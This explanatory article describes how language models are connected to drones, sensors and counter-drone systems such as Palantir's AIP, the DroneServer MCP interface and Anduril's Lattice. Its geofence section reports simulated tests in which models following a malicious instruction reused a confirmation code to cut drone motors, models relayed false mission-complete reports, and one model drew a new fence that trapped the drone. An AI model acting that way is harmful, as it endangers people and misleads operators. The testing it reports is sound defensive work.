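# Language models as command interfaces to sensors, drones and counter-drone systems

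## What does it mean for a language model to command a drone or a sensor?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use language models to answer questions and draft documents, but the models can also write instructions for other programs, including those that control a camera, a radar or an aircraft. Since 2023, companies and armed forces have connected language models in this way to drones, sensors and defences against hostile drones. When a model "commands" a drone, a person usually types or speaks an order, the model rewrites it in a form that existing software accepts, and that software flies the aircraft.

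In April 2023 Palantir, an American data-analytics company with military, intelligence and police customers, gave an early public demonstration in a video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which runs language models on a customer's private network. In the fictional scenario, as AI News (2023) described it, an operator watching eastern Europe receives an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. The operator asks in a chat window which enemy units are in the region, then requests new imagery at a resolution of one metre or better. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, takes the pictures, and according to Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* they show a T-80, a Soviet-era tank. The operator asks for three ways to attack it. The chatbot suggests an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or troops with Javelin anti-tank missiles,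 and the operator sends the list up the chain of command.

*Battlefield Chat*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, noted that a separate object-detection model, rather than the language model, picked out the tank in satellite imagery. The operator decided to look closer and to ask for options. The language model generated the options and so determined which three the commander would see. The commander chose the troops, and the system then produced a battle plan with a route to the tank. The commander also ordered an electronic-warfare specialist to jam the tank's communications. The published accounts end with that order, before any shot is fired.

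Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* complained at the time that the operator in the video "appears to do little more than nod along", and Vice made much the same complaint. Both also pointed out that Palantir had not explained what would happen when a model made something up. The complaint about the operator fits the video, though a sales video is poor evidence of how a trained unit would behave.

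The models shown were FLAN-T5 XL, Dolly-v2-12b and a version of GPT-NeoX-20B, freely available systems with between 3 and 20 billion parameters that were far weaker than anything a buyer would choose today. Just a week earlier, Palantir's technology chief had listed assistants for operational planning among the future uses of language models (Sankar (2023), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*). AIP was still in use in March 2026, but it now relied on the best commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, as Fortune (2026) reported. Palantir had by then become the Pentagon's main channel for using Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026).

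### The parts of the system

That history depends on a distinction between a model's weights and its scaffolding. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Scaffolding is the software around the model that supplies its standing instructions, tools and memory and checks its output. An engineer can rebuild the scaffolding without changing the weights, so a general-purpose chatbot can be put into a military system without retraining. Doing so still takes work, and Sankar told the senators that it was a mistake to think of AI as a plug-and-play tool.

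A language model only produces text. It connects to other software through tool calls, each of which is a structured request for another program to do something, such as send a drone to a point. The scaffolding identifies the request in the model's text and passes it to a program that can carry it out. Palantir's *Tools*, a page of the company's technical documentation, describes several tools. One lets the model look up information, limited to the types of object the customer specifies. Another, called an Action, lets it change the platform's records. A third triggers operations in other Palantir applications, and a fourth lets the model pause and request clarification from the user. In the simplest arrangement, the scaffolding describes the tools in the model's instructions, which works with every model the platform offers.

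A language model's tool call usually goes to command-and-control software, which operators use to see the situation and give tasks to sensors, vehicles and weapons. One example is Lattice, from the American arms company Anduril. For each object the sensors find, the software keeps a track, which is a running record of position, speed and likely identity. A good track normally needs sensor fusion, the combining of radar, camera, radio and other readings into one picture. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study of drone defence from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why. Radar locates accurately but gives away its own position, microphones are cheap and hard to detect but have a short range, and cameras can show a drone's model but work poorly in fog. In the best defences, according to the study, a microphone or radio receiver detects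 something first and then directs a camera or radar at it.

An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a jammer, a gun, a missile, or an interceptor drone that rams its target. Weapon release is the decision and signal that let a weapon fire, launch or detonate. A language model can be connected to much of this machinery without being connected to weapon release, and a report that a model "controls drones" does not establish whether it has that connection.

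Where the model runs also matters. In cloud deployment it runs in a data centre and the operator reaches it over a network. In edge deployment it runs on the vehicle or close by. Claude came to the Pentagon's classified networks through the cloud. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure platforms and cloud services that hosted it. Palantir had advertised AIP for both settings, from classified networks to devices at the "tactical edge". A drone that loses its radio link, for example to jamming, can't reach a model in a data centre. A model on the drone still works without the link, but it has to run on the computer and battery that the drone can carry.

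### The sequence of an engagement

An engagement runs from noticing an object to checking whether an attack on it worked. Armed forces divide it into stages in different ways. US joint targeting doctrine (U.S. Department of Defense (2018)) has steps named find, fix, track, target and engage, while an American counter-drone handbook described by Task & Purpose divides the process into detecting, tracking and identifying, defeating, and reporting. Six stages are enough to show where a language model fits, and software was already used in all six before language models arrived.

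1. Detect: a sensor notices that something is there. MDARS, a robot that patrols military storage sites, could already spot an intruder with its own infrared and radar sensors, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.
2. Track: the system follows the object as it moves. Fire-control radars could follow many objects at once and pass their positions to an interceptor.
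3. Identify: someone or something establishes what the object is and whether it is hostile. Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s and compares an object's signature (a tank's shape, a submarine's sound) with templates in a stored library.
4. Decide: someone or something settles whether to act, and with which effector. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence could estimate where an incoming missile would come down and suggest saving the interceptor if nothing important lay there.
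5. Engage: the effector acts. The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires on incoming missiles automatically, in 1980.
6. Assess: the defender checks the result and decides whether to attack again. Phalanx makes this check itself, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet.

Engagements were automated before language models were used in them. A gun that entered service more than forty years ago can run the entire sequence alone. But each older program did one job and needed its own kind of input. Target recognition worked for large, well-defined objects such as tanks and aircraft, and its false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Most drones with "autonomous navigation" only followed a series of coordinates that a person had entered. SIPRI found in October 2017 that no deployed system could produce an advanced analysis of a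 situation, such as one that would pick out suspicious behaviour. A language model accepts a request in ordinary words and can pass it to any of these programs, at one or several stages of the sequence.

### Four roles for the model

The least ambitious role is that of an adviser, which reads reports and sensor records and summarises them for a person. Satu Johansson and Taneli Riihonen of Tampere University tested this role in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), using Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They asked it about possible military uses and had it summarise a handbook and a mission report. It summarised well, but its suggestions changed for no apparent reason when they repeated a conversation on another day. They also counted delay as an obstacle to real-time use. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so these particular failures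 are weak evidence about current models. The finding that summarising is the easiest fit is more likely to still hold.

A model acting as a translator turns a person's order into tool calls. A typical case is the request in Palantir's video for imagery "at a resolution of one metre or higher". The person has already decided what to do, and the model has to get the place, the sensor and the resolution right. The drone's autopilot or remote crew still flies it.

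A planner has more latitude, because the person states a goal and the model works out which vehicle does what. Software that turns one commander's intent into coordinated tasks for many uncrewed vehicles is called an orchestrator, and it does not have to contain a language model. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, 13 uncrewed boats used purpose-built control software to surround a vessel together under a single human supervisor. When the planner is a language model, the commander can state the goal in a sentence, and every task that follows depends on how the model interprets that sentence.

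The onboard controller is the role closest to what people imagine when they hear that an AI flies a drone. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and repeatedly outputs movement commands as the scene changes. Delay matters far more in this role than in the others, because a late command can cause a collision.

In Palantir's video, the model filled three of these roles through a single chat window in one short scenario. It advised when it guessed what the enemy's units were, translated when it ordered the imagery, and planned when it assigned jammers to communications targets. The published accounts do not indicate that it flew the Reaper.

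An outsider learns more from a language model's role than from its brand, because the role determines what happens when the model makes a mistake. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI (2025) distinguish systems that inform a human decision from weapons that act on their own. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once. They point out that the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only when a person acts on it. The four roles differ in how directly an error leads to action. A reader can catch an adviser's false statement before acting on it. A translator's wrong coordinate may send a drone to the wrong field before anyone notices, a planner's misreading can misdirect a whole group of vehicles, and a controller's error takes effect immediately as a movement.

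The choice of model matters because a better model makes fewer mistakes in every role. But a model's name doesn't indicate what those mistakes can affect, and a customer can swap one model for another while leaving every connection in place, as the history of AIP shows. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) takes a similar view of military AI in general and examines particular uses separately, from processing intelligence to guiding a weapon in the final approach to its target. Blanchard and Bruun concede, however, that the difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon can blur in practice, depending on how a force deploys the system.

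### Approval and supervision

A description of any such system should also cover what the human has to do. Human Rights Watch, the campaign group, supplied the usual terms in 2012. With a human "in the loop", a weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself under the supervision of a person who can override it. "Out of the loop" means it needs no human input once active, which is roughly what US policy means by an autonomous weapon system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, the US definitions also rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than on the machine's sophistication.

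If an operator does nothing because they are distracted, unsure or disconnected, a weapon that needs their approval for each act will not fire, but one that they can only step in to stop may still fire. This second arrangement, supervision, therefore protects people only when the supervisor can notice an error, understand it and stop it in the time available.

Both arrangements were common well before language models. SIPRI counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of them, software helped find or select targets but a human decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without a human's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, vehicles or bases from incoming projectiles. For 31 more, it was unclear from public records whether they could do so. (The rest were almost all unarmed.) Militaries gave up human approval to gain speed. The Navy built its close-in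 guns to respond faster than humans can, as Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, and a sailor who had to press a button for each missile would press it too late. Adding a language model does not remove this time limit, and a slow model leaves even less time to respond.

Approval can fail as a safeguard because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can reduce the human to a passive approver of recommendations, which is what the reporters thought they saw in Palantir's video. A person can also approve only the options they are shown. The commander in that scenario chose among three options the model had written, and nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone asked what it had left out.

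Whether a model's command runs automatically or waits for a person to confirm it can depend on a software setting. Palantir, for example, lets customers configure an Action either way. These Actions edit records in a general business platform, which is far from releasing a weapon. But the setting is part of the scaffolding around the model, so an administrator can remove the confirmation step without retraining or replacing the model, and the operator's chat window may look much the same afterwards.

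## How does a plain-language order reach a drone?

In February 2023, a Microsoft research group used ChatGPT to fly a small drone (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023, *ChatGPT for Robotics*). Normally, an engineer had to write new code to change what a robot did. The group wanted people who could not program to give the orders, and they managed this without retraining the model. They first wrote a short library of functions with descriptive names, such as one that flies the drone to a position. They then described the task and the available functions to ChatGPT in ordinary text, and it wrote a program using those functions. The user read the program or ran it in a simulator, typed corrections, and sent it to the robot only when satisfied.

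A single "move" function in the library could run a whole program for planning motion and avoiding obstacles, so ChatGPT did not have to write one. For the real flight, the researchers also gave ChatGPT a list of the objects in the room with their coordinates. When a thirsty user asked for something healthy after the gym, ChatGPT only had to pick the coconut water from the list and send the drone there. In a simulated inspection with two wind turbines, it asked which one the user meant. It did worse when it had to write the flight code itself. Its obstacle-avoidance routine left out steps about which way the drone was facing until a person pointed them out.

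Vemprala and colleagues warned that such tools "should not be given full control of the robotics pipeline", especially where safety is at stake. Microsoft's *ChatGPT for Robotics*, a web summary of the same work, advised users to test the programs in simulation first. In most of the demonstrations, ChatGPT received no feedback from the flight after writing its program. Several later designs send the drone's reports back to the model during the flight.

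### From a spoken order to a search pattern

Suppose a coastguard officer says, "Search the coast from the harbour to the lighthouse for a missing white fishing boat. I have three drones." Speech recognition software, usually separate from the language model, first turns the speech into text. The research systems described below skip this stage because their users type. Transcription errors are hard to catch later because an order can make sense with either "fifteen kilometres" or "fifty kilometres". An interface that shows the officer the transcript gives them a chance to correct it.

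A language model is most needed at the interpretation stage. It has to extract a place, an object and a number of aircraft from a loosely worded sentence, and identify missing details, such as how far out to sea to look. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, give the example of a pilot who wants to check all the forests within 5 km of Purdue University. Their model extracts the reference point (the university), the kind of place (forests) and the radius, then updates the request when the pilot adds that five drones are available. An ordinary map service, rather than the model, looks up where the forests are. In the boat search, a map service would likewise supply the coordinates of the harbour and the lighthouse.

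The drones still need routes to cover the stretch of coast. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) simulated similar searches, including one for oil slicks on coastal water. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, marks points to inspect on an older map of the area. It puts one point on each building but spreads points evenly over water or forest, because a drone sent to a single point in the middle of a lake would not survey the whole lake. Conventional software then divides the points among the drones. It starts with the farthest point and assigns each point to the drone whose route would be shortest after adding it, since the search ends only when the last drone is home.

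An early version let the language model write the code for this division. One model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route, so the researchers moved the geometry into a fixed tool that works the same way whichever model calls it. The operator sees the points on the map before the drones leave, when a cove missing from the boat search is easiest to fix. In five of the 11 simulated missions that failed, the model had placed no point near the incident.

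The conventional part of the plan is also predictable. In the simulated searches for a burning house, flight time was about 332 + 174/*N* seconds for *N* drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the flight to the area and back, which every drone must make. Adding a second drone saves about 87 seconds, but adding a fifth saves less than nine.

Once the officer accepts the plan, the language model issues tool calls to take off, go to a point and take pictures. Ordinary software checks each request and passes it to the autopilot, the program on the drone's flight-control board that keeps the aircraft stable and flies it to the point. The drone sends back its position, battery level and flight mode. A person or a program also has to check the pictures. In Sautenkov and colleagues' design, a vision-language model small enough to run on a drone scores a frame every 16 metres for the chance that it shows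 the incident. Frames that score above a threshold go back to the ground with their coordinates. A mission typically produced 37 such frames, many of them false alarms, so the officer would still have to sort through them.

Researchers have tried language models along this whole path. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, classified 74 papers and found models that parse orders, plan for one or more drones, generate commands and write reports. Recent designs differ in how much of the path they hand over to a model.

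### A parser with pilots at every stage

Yuan and colleagues give the language model the smallest role. In their system, NELV, a small model called Phi-4-mini turns the pilot's sentences into a list of places and constraints, and conventional algorithms do everything after that. NELV is meant for aircraft as large as the Windracers ULTRA, a fixed-wing drone that weighs up to 510 kg at take-off and needs a runway.

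A route planner chooses which places to visit and in what order. It scores each leg as *α* × cost − (1 − *α*) × reward, where cost covers things like fuel and reward is the value of visiting the next stop, and it looks for the route with the lowest total. A path planner then fills in the points between stops. It scores each candidate path on distance, weather and risk to people below, and adds a penalty for broken rules, such as crossing closed airspace. The penalty carries a much larger weight, so a shorter flight cannot make up for crossing closed airspace. The planner starts from random paths and repeatedly shifts them towards the best ones found so far. A final program adds standard take-off and landing circuits.

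The pilot approves the plan, the route and the path in turn before uploading anything, and can still move or delete points on a map during the flight. The pilot would therefore have several chances to catch a misheard place name. But these checks take attention, and the pilot has little to spare when a boat is missing.

Yuan and colleagues chose this arrangement because they judged general models such as GPT-4o unable to plan flights safely. That reason has weakened, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Conventional planners still have the advantage that an engineer can inspect the rule they apply. The same paper defines five levels of automation. At Level 1, where NELV stands, the model only parses language. Levels 2 to 4 cover route planning, path planning and execution, and at Level 5 the model acts as the autopilot.

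### A shared protocol between models and drones

Javier Ramos Silva and Peter Burke of the University of California, Irvine, place their own system at Level 4, where the model issues flight commands itself while a human safety pilot stands by. They first published it in January 2026 and have since added many more flights. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), they try to avoid building a separate connection between every language model and every type of drone, which would require *N* × *M* connections for *N* models and *M* types of drone.

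Ramos Silva and Burke's program, DroneServer, joins two open standards. Many drones, including those running ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots, already use the MAVLink message standard to receive commands and report their state. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later gave to a Linux Foundation body, standardises how a program lists its tools for AI applications, describes what each one does and what inputs it needs, accepts requests to use them, and returns the results. DroneServer offers 98 such tools through MCP and sends commands to drones through MAVLink.

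The host application, which is the program the operator types into, handles the protocol for the language model. It fetches the list of tools, translates it into the form that the model's provider expects, and sends it to the model along with the order. It then passes each tool call to DroneServer and returns the result to the model so that the model can request the next step. To change models, an engineer replaces only the thin layer that translates for the provider, leaving the tools, checks and aircraft unchanged.

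Ramos Silva and Burke ran 11 model configurations from four companies through the unchanged interface in simulation. Six models, each from a different provider, also commanded real quadcopters in a netted cage. This is good evidence that the models are interchangeable, but not that they fly equally well. Swapping in a small model can be a problem because the host has to send the descriptions of all 98 tools, about 22,000 tokens (fragments of words), with every request. One model running on a laptop ran out of time in all three trials without completing a turn.

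A host can also offer the model tools from several servers at once. In one set of simulated missions, the model looked up the nearest hospital through a Google map service and flew the drone there with DroneServer's tools. A coastguard could add a tide or weather service in the same way.

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, built a similar system for groups of simulated drones. Each drone has a machine-readable description of what it can do and report, and a directory lets the model find the drones it needs. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) instead puts a small model on board each drone. Each model acts through MCP tool calls, and the drones send messages to one another.

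### Models that write the mission program

A model can also write the whole mission in advance, as ChatGPT did for Microsoft. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) gives the model a request, descriptions of the available functions and fixed flight rules. It adds facts about the mission: the drone's battery and sensors, the image detectors it can run, the obstacles and the permitted corridors. In one real-world test, the request was to search an area for a person in a hazard vest. The program, like one for a boat search, had to fly a search pattern, run a detector on the video, and switch to following the person once the detector found them.

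Such a program doesn't need the model during the flight, so it can react to a detection at once. But the model also can't respond when something unforeseen happens, and any mistake it made is already in the program. Writing the program takes time too, up to about three minutes in AeroGen. The TypeFly system cuts this delay by restricting the model to a tiny language with words for actions such as taking off, moving, turning and sensing. TypeFly produces a program in under half a second, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

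Because the program is complete before take-off, other software can test it first. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) does this in stages. Conventional software checks that the program is valid and calls only functions that exist. A language model compares the program with the request to catch errors such as a delivery flight that never returns to base. A simulator then flies the mission, and a checker examines the resulting track. Some faults appear only in the track, such as a path through an obstacle or a strip of the search area that the drone never covered. If the program fails at any stage, the system sends it back with a diagnosis to the model that wrote it. After three unsuccessful rewrites, the system calls in a person.

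For open-ended missions, though, a language model does the final check. It assesses the track from a list of positions and a written description of the obstacles, without calculating the distances separately. By default, the same model writes and checks the program, so it could repeat its own misinterpretation. Astu and colleagues state that passing the check does not formally guarantee safety, and they keep real flights under supervision.

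### Why the model stays out of the fast control loop

A quadcopter stays level only through constant small corrections to its motor speeds. In Ramos Silva and Burke's aircraft, the flight controller makes these corrections hundreds of times a second. A language model in a data centre takes on the order of a second to choose its next tool call, and the network adds further delay, so an aircraft that relied on the model for balance would fall before the first correction arrived. A delay of a second or two hardly matters if the model only names the next point on the coast, because the autopilot keeps the drone steady in the meantime. If the link fails, the autopilot can circle or fly home without instructions.

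Communication links do fail in places where people go missing. Ping, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models-Enabled UAV Swarm* that mobile-phone masts serve users on the ground and leave gaps in aerial coverage, and that hills and dense vegetation weaken ground radio signals. Satellites fill many of those gaps.

Language models are also poor at waiting, because they have no clock and can let time pass only by making another request. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hover for about ten seconds in simulation, the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Without a tool for waiting, a model will order the next leg immediately after ordering take-off, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height.

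For a long search, their server therefore uploads the whole route to the autopilot and tracks progress itself. The server also sends the drone home if the battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%, without involving the model. In one simulated 37.8-minute survey started by a script, the controlling program disappeared for four minutes, and the drone still finished the survey.

Reports back to the model need the same care. An early version of the server sometimes reported that a mission was complete when the drone had never flown its route, and models passed the false report on to the operator. In the boat search, an officer could then cross off a stretch of water that nobody had searched. Ramos Silva and Burke concluded that the component that holds the mission's state should report it.

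Of the 52 developers who answered Chen and colleagues' survey, 82.7% preferred a model that assists on board over one that controls the drone directly.

### Geofences and command checks

A geofence is a boundary on the map that software will not let a drone cross. For the coastal search, it might enclose the shore and a few kilometres of sea but leave out a nearby airport. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an "untrusted commander" that may be mistaken or have picked up a malicious instruction, and they put the fence in DroneServer, between the model and the aircraft. Some drones have their own fence, but it can be switched off without anyone noticing.

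Every tool call passes through a fixed series of checks. The software confirms that the caller has permission, limits how often it can make requests, and compares the altitude, speed and destination with set limits and the geofence. It also checks the state of the aircraft. If the position data is out of date, the drone may land or return home but may not take off or start a new leg. The software checks a planned route as a whole before uploading it, and logs every decision. The checks and logging add only about 0.12 milliseconds to a call.

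To test the fence, the researchers ordered models to fly a simulated drone 50 kilometres north, far outside it. The model refused in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server blocked it every time. During a flight with a real drone, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and then landed normally.

Confirmation steps were weaker. For a dangerous request, such as cutting the motors, DroneServer first returns a warning and a one-time code, and the caller must repeat the request with the code. This stops accidents and invented codes. But the model receives the code along with the warning, and some models that were following a malicious instruction repeated the request with the code and cut the motors of the simulated drone. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest putting the second step outside the model's reach, by sending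 it to a person or a separate channel. In tests that the researchers wrote themselves and ran mainly in simulation, only the fixed limits on altitude, speed and area held every time.

MCP does not supply these limits, so the designer of each server has to add them. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of another protocol in which MCP's ordinary format checks stopped none of 138 attempts to use a device beyond its permissions. Iannoli and colleagues check inputs at the drone's own interface, which rejects, for instance, a take-off to a height of zero. They also insert extra written instructions when a mission goes off course, though such text can only steer a model, not block a command.

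Errors also occur in the conventional software. Drones measure height from sea level, from the take-off point or downwards, and five times during development a mix-up turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground. A model with permission to change the fence can also cause problems. In one simulated mission, a model flew the drone to its hospital, drew a new fence around the hospital and activated the fence. The server then rejected every command that would have brought the drone home.

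Even a perfect geofence only limits where the drones can go. If the model confuses two lighthouses inside the permitted area, every command will pass the checks, but the drones will search the wrong bay.

### Models closer to the motors

A vision-language-action model produces movements directly, without the library of named functions. Developers usually train it on recordings that pair camera images and a written instruction with the movements a skilled operator made. Given an instruction such as "follow the shoreline and approach the white boat", it outputs a small movement for each new image, perhaps slightly forward and to the left, often several times a second. RT-1, an early example from 2022, was a robot model that learned to turn a spoken or written command into low-level actions without high-level functions in between, according to Vemprala and colleagues.

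On a drone, the learned model usually outputs a speed and direction or a short displacement, and the ordinary flight controller works out how fast each propeller should turn. The model still controls movement much more directly than one that names a point on a map, so developers want it to be small and fast, and preferably to run on board.

This approach suits tasks that are hard to express in coordinates. A drifting boat won't stay at its last reported position, and the best angle for reading the name on its hull depends on the waves and the light. But the approach takes a lot of training data, and a model trained on one machine's cameras and movements may not work on another. A chatbot that uses MCP needs only a description of a new drone's tools to control it.

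Supervision is also harder, because the officer no longer has a list of waypoints to check before take-off and can't tell from a stream of small movements which boat the model is heading for. Geofences and speed limits still work, because they apply to the aircraft's position and motion regardless of what produced them. A designer can keep some of the officer's oversight by combining the two kinds of model. The language model sends the drone to a reported sighting through an ordinary tool call, the software checks the destination, and the vision-language-action model flies only the last few dozen metres.

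## What can a language model add to counter-drone defence?

A few seconds' delay in a language model's reply hardly matters in a search for a missing boat, but an attacking drone may leave the people under it less than a minute to respond. Defence against drones was still the first task that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anduril, the maker of Lattice, chose when they agreed to work together in December 2024.

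### The Anduril and OpenAI partnership

In their announcement of 4 December, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said they would explore how OpenAI's models could quickly combine time-sensitive data, reduce human operators' workload and give them a better picture of their surroundings. They also said they would train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. Most of the systems described so far, by contrast, use a general-purpose model without retraining it. The companies did not specify which model they would train, or how.

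In Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), an Anduril spokesperson said the language model would help turn masses of data into something operators and analysts could use. The model would act as an adviser, helping operators assess drone threats faster and more accurately while they still made the decisions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal with Anduril OpenAI's most significant push into defence so far. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* noted that Anthropic had made a deal with Palantir a month earlier.

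Some OpenAI employees objected on internal forums the same day. The Washington Post read their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarised its report. Employees doubted that the company could confine its technology to defence against drones, and asked how it would prevent the technology from being used against aircraft with people aboard. One accused the company of playing down the implications of working with a weapons maker, and another worried about its reputation. Others supported the deal.

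Executives replied that the work with Anduril covered only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments needed advanced technology, since authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the US also arms authoritarian allies.

The argument about authoritarian states is a reason to work with the military, but it doesn't answer the employees' question about how OpenAI would limit the technology to drones. The announcement doesn't answer it either, and contains no clause that rules out other uses. The employees who asked about crewed aircraft had good reason to, because the announcement counts "legacy manned platforms", which means older aircraft with crews, among the aerial threats to American forces.

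Neither company appears to have released test results from the partnership, a description of a trained model or a demonstration of one working inside Lattice. The main announcements of Lattice's later military contracts don't mention OpenAI. The work may be secret, or it may have produced nothing. OpenAI has since made a separate agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over that agreement in March 2026, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

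### What Lattice does

Shortly before the announcement, Anduril showed a reporter from MIT Technology Review how Lattice would handle a drone attack on a base, the partnership's central concern. *We saw a demo of the new AI system* (2024) describes the demonstration at a test site in the California hills. As a truck drove towards the base, a Sentry, a tower fitted with cameras and other sensors, identified it as a possible threat, and a dot appeared on the operator's screen. Lattice gave the operator the option to send a Ghost surveillance drone to watch the truck. He clicked, and the Ghost flew there autonomously, using the location from the tower.

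The truck then went behind some hills, out of view of the tower's camera. Its location stayed on the screen because the Ghost had already found it. Sensor fusion lets the system keep tracking the truck when one camera loses sight of it.

Someone got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labelled it as another threat and prompted the operator to decide whether to send an attack drone. The attack drone flew itself to the intruder and locked on, and one more click would have made it ram the intruder. The demonstration stopped there because Anduril is not allowed to bring down drones at that site. The whole engagement would have taken the operator three clicks.

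Many units have nothing like this. According to the same account, one soldier might turn a camera by hand to look for a drone, then send its position through a basic messaging app to another soldier at the weapon. Lattice replaces the messages with a shared network, in which each device publishes its data and subscribes to data from others, including devices made by other companies. Army Technology adds that machine learning filters the incoming data so that users see only what is relevant and can then give instructions to other equipment. The filtering gives the operator less to read, but it also means that some data is hidden from the operator before any language model is involved.

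### How the US military adopted it

In October 2025 the US Army announced that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that matches a target with an effector and directs the effector onto it. The Army ran the competition with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). In November Anduril announced that Lattice would be the fire-control platform for the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver programme.

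*Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), a company release reprinted by ASDNews, describes a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range in Arizona. It reports that Lattice integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and effector within hours, and that live fire brought down four targets in four attempts. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) attributes these figures to the company. The Army's short notice on the competition gives no scores.

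Four hits in four attempts are weak evidence of a high hit rate. A system that destroys half its targets would hit all four about once in 16 such tests (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and one that destroys two-thirds would do so about once in five. The release also omits how fast the targets flew, how far away they were and whether they came singly or together. The last omission matters because the release opens with the danger of small drones attacking by the hundred.

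The next customer was Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which coordinates counter-drone work across the Pentagon and other federal agencies. In March 2026 it chose Lattice as its common command-and-control platform, so that soldiers and federal agents could share one picture of the airspace. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026) reports that its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said testing had shown the need for a common system and a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it. Agencies can now buy through a single $20 billion purchasing agreement. COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS* reported that the task force's first order was worth $87 million.

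In September 2026 US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, used Lattice as the central system for Falcon Peak 26.2, a counter-drone exercise at Yuma. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes trials of interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors. At least 20 companies took part, and they had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice. An official at the range spoke of 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept a drone, though it is unclear whether this meant for each company or for all of them together. The desert represented the Mexican border, where cartels use drones to smuggle drugs and watch troops. A spokesperson said the command wanted technology that could identify hobbyists' drones as well as hostile ones.

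Vincent photographed a pile of broken drones, so some of the weapons evidently worked. But her report contains no hit rate, false-alarm count or time from detection to interception. The exercise could test whether many companies' equipment would work through one program, which is the problem the task force had bought Lattice to solve. It could not show whether Lattice was better than a rival product, because the organisers used Lattice as the standard for measuring everything else.

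The Pentagon wants to move even faster. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance on its slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

### Which of these functions use a language model?

None of the public accounts of the California demonstration, the Yuma trial or Falcon Peak mentions a language model. They refer throughout to "AI", which readers might take to mean a chatbot because ChatGPT's maker is a partner. The functions they describe don't require a language model. Computer vision, which is software trained on images, can recognise a truck, and tracking software is older than language models. Even Lattice's question to the operator about whether to send a drone to look could come from a fixed rule about unknown objects that approach a base.

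The only function publicly tied to a language model is turning data into a readable assessment for the operator. This was a plan in the 2024 announcement, and it is unknown whether the function ever ran in a fielded version of Lattice.

### A time budget

A rough calculation shows how much time such an assessment would have. All its durations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of Lattice or any other product.

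Suppose a small drone flies straight at a base at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h. The defenders have 100 seconds if a sensor detects it at 3 kilometres, and 33 seconds if it is detected at 1 kilometre. Software takes 10 seconds to establish a steady track and classify the object. A language model takes 5 seconds to write a short assessment. The operator takes 15 seconds to read it, look at the camera picture and decide. An interceptor drone then takes 5 seconds to launch.

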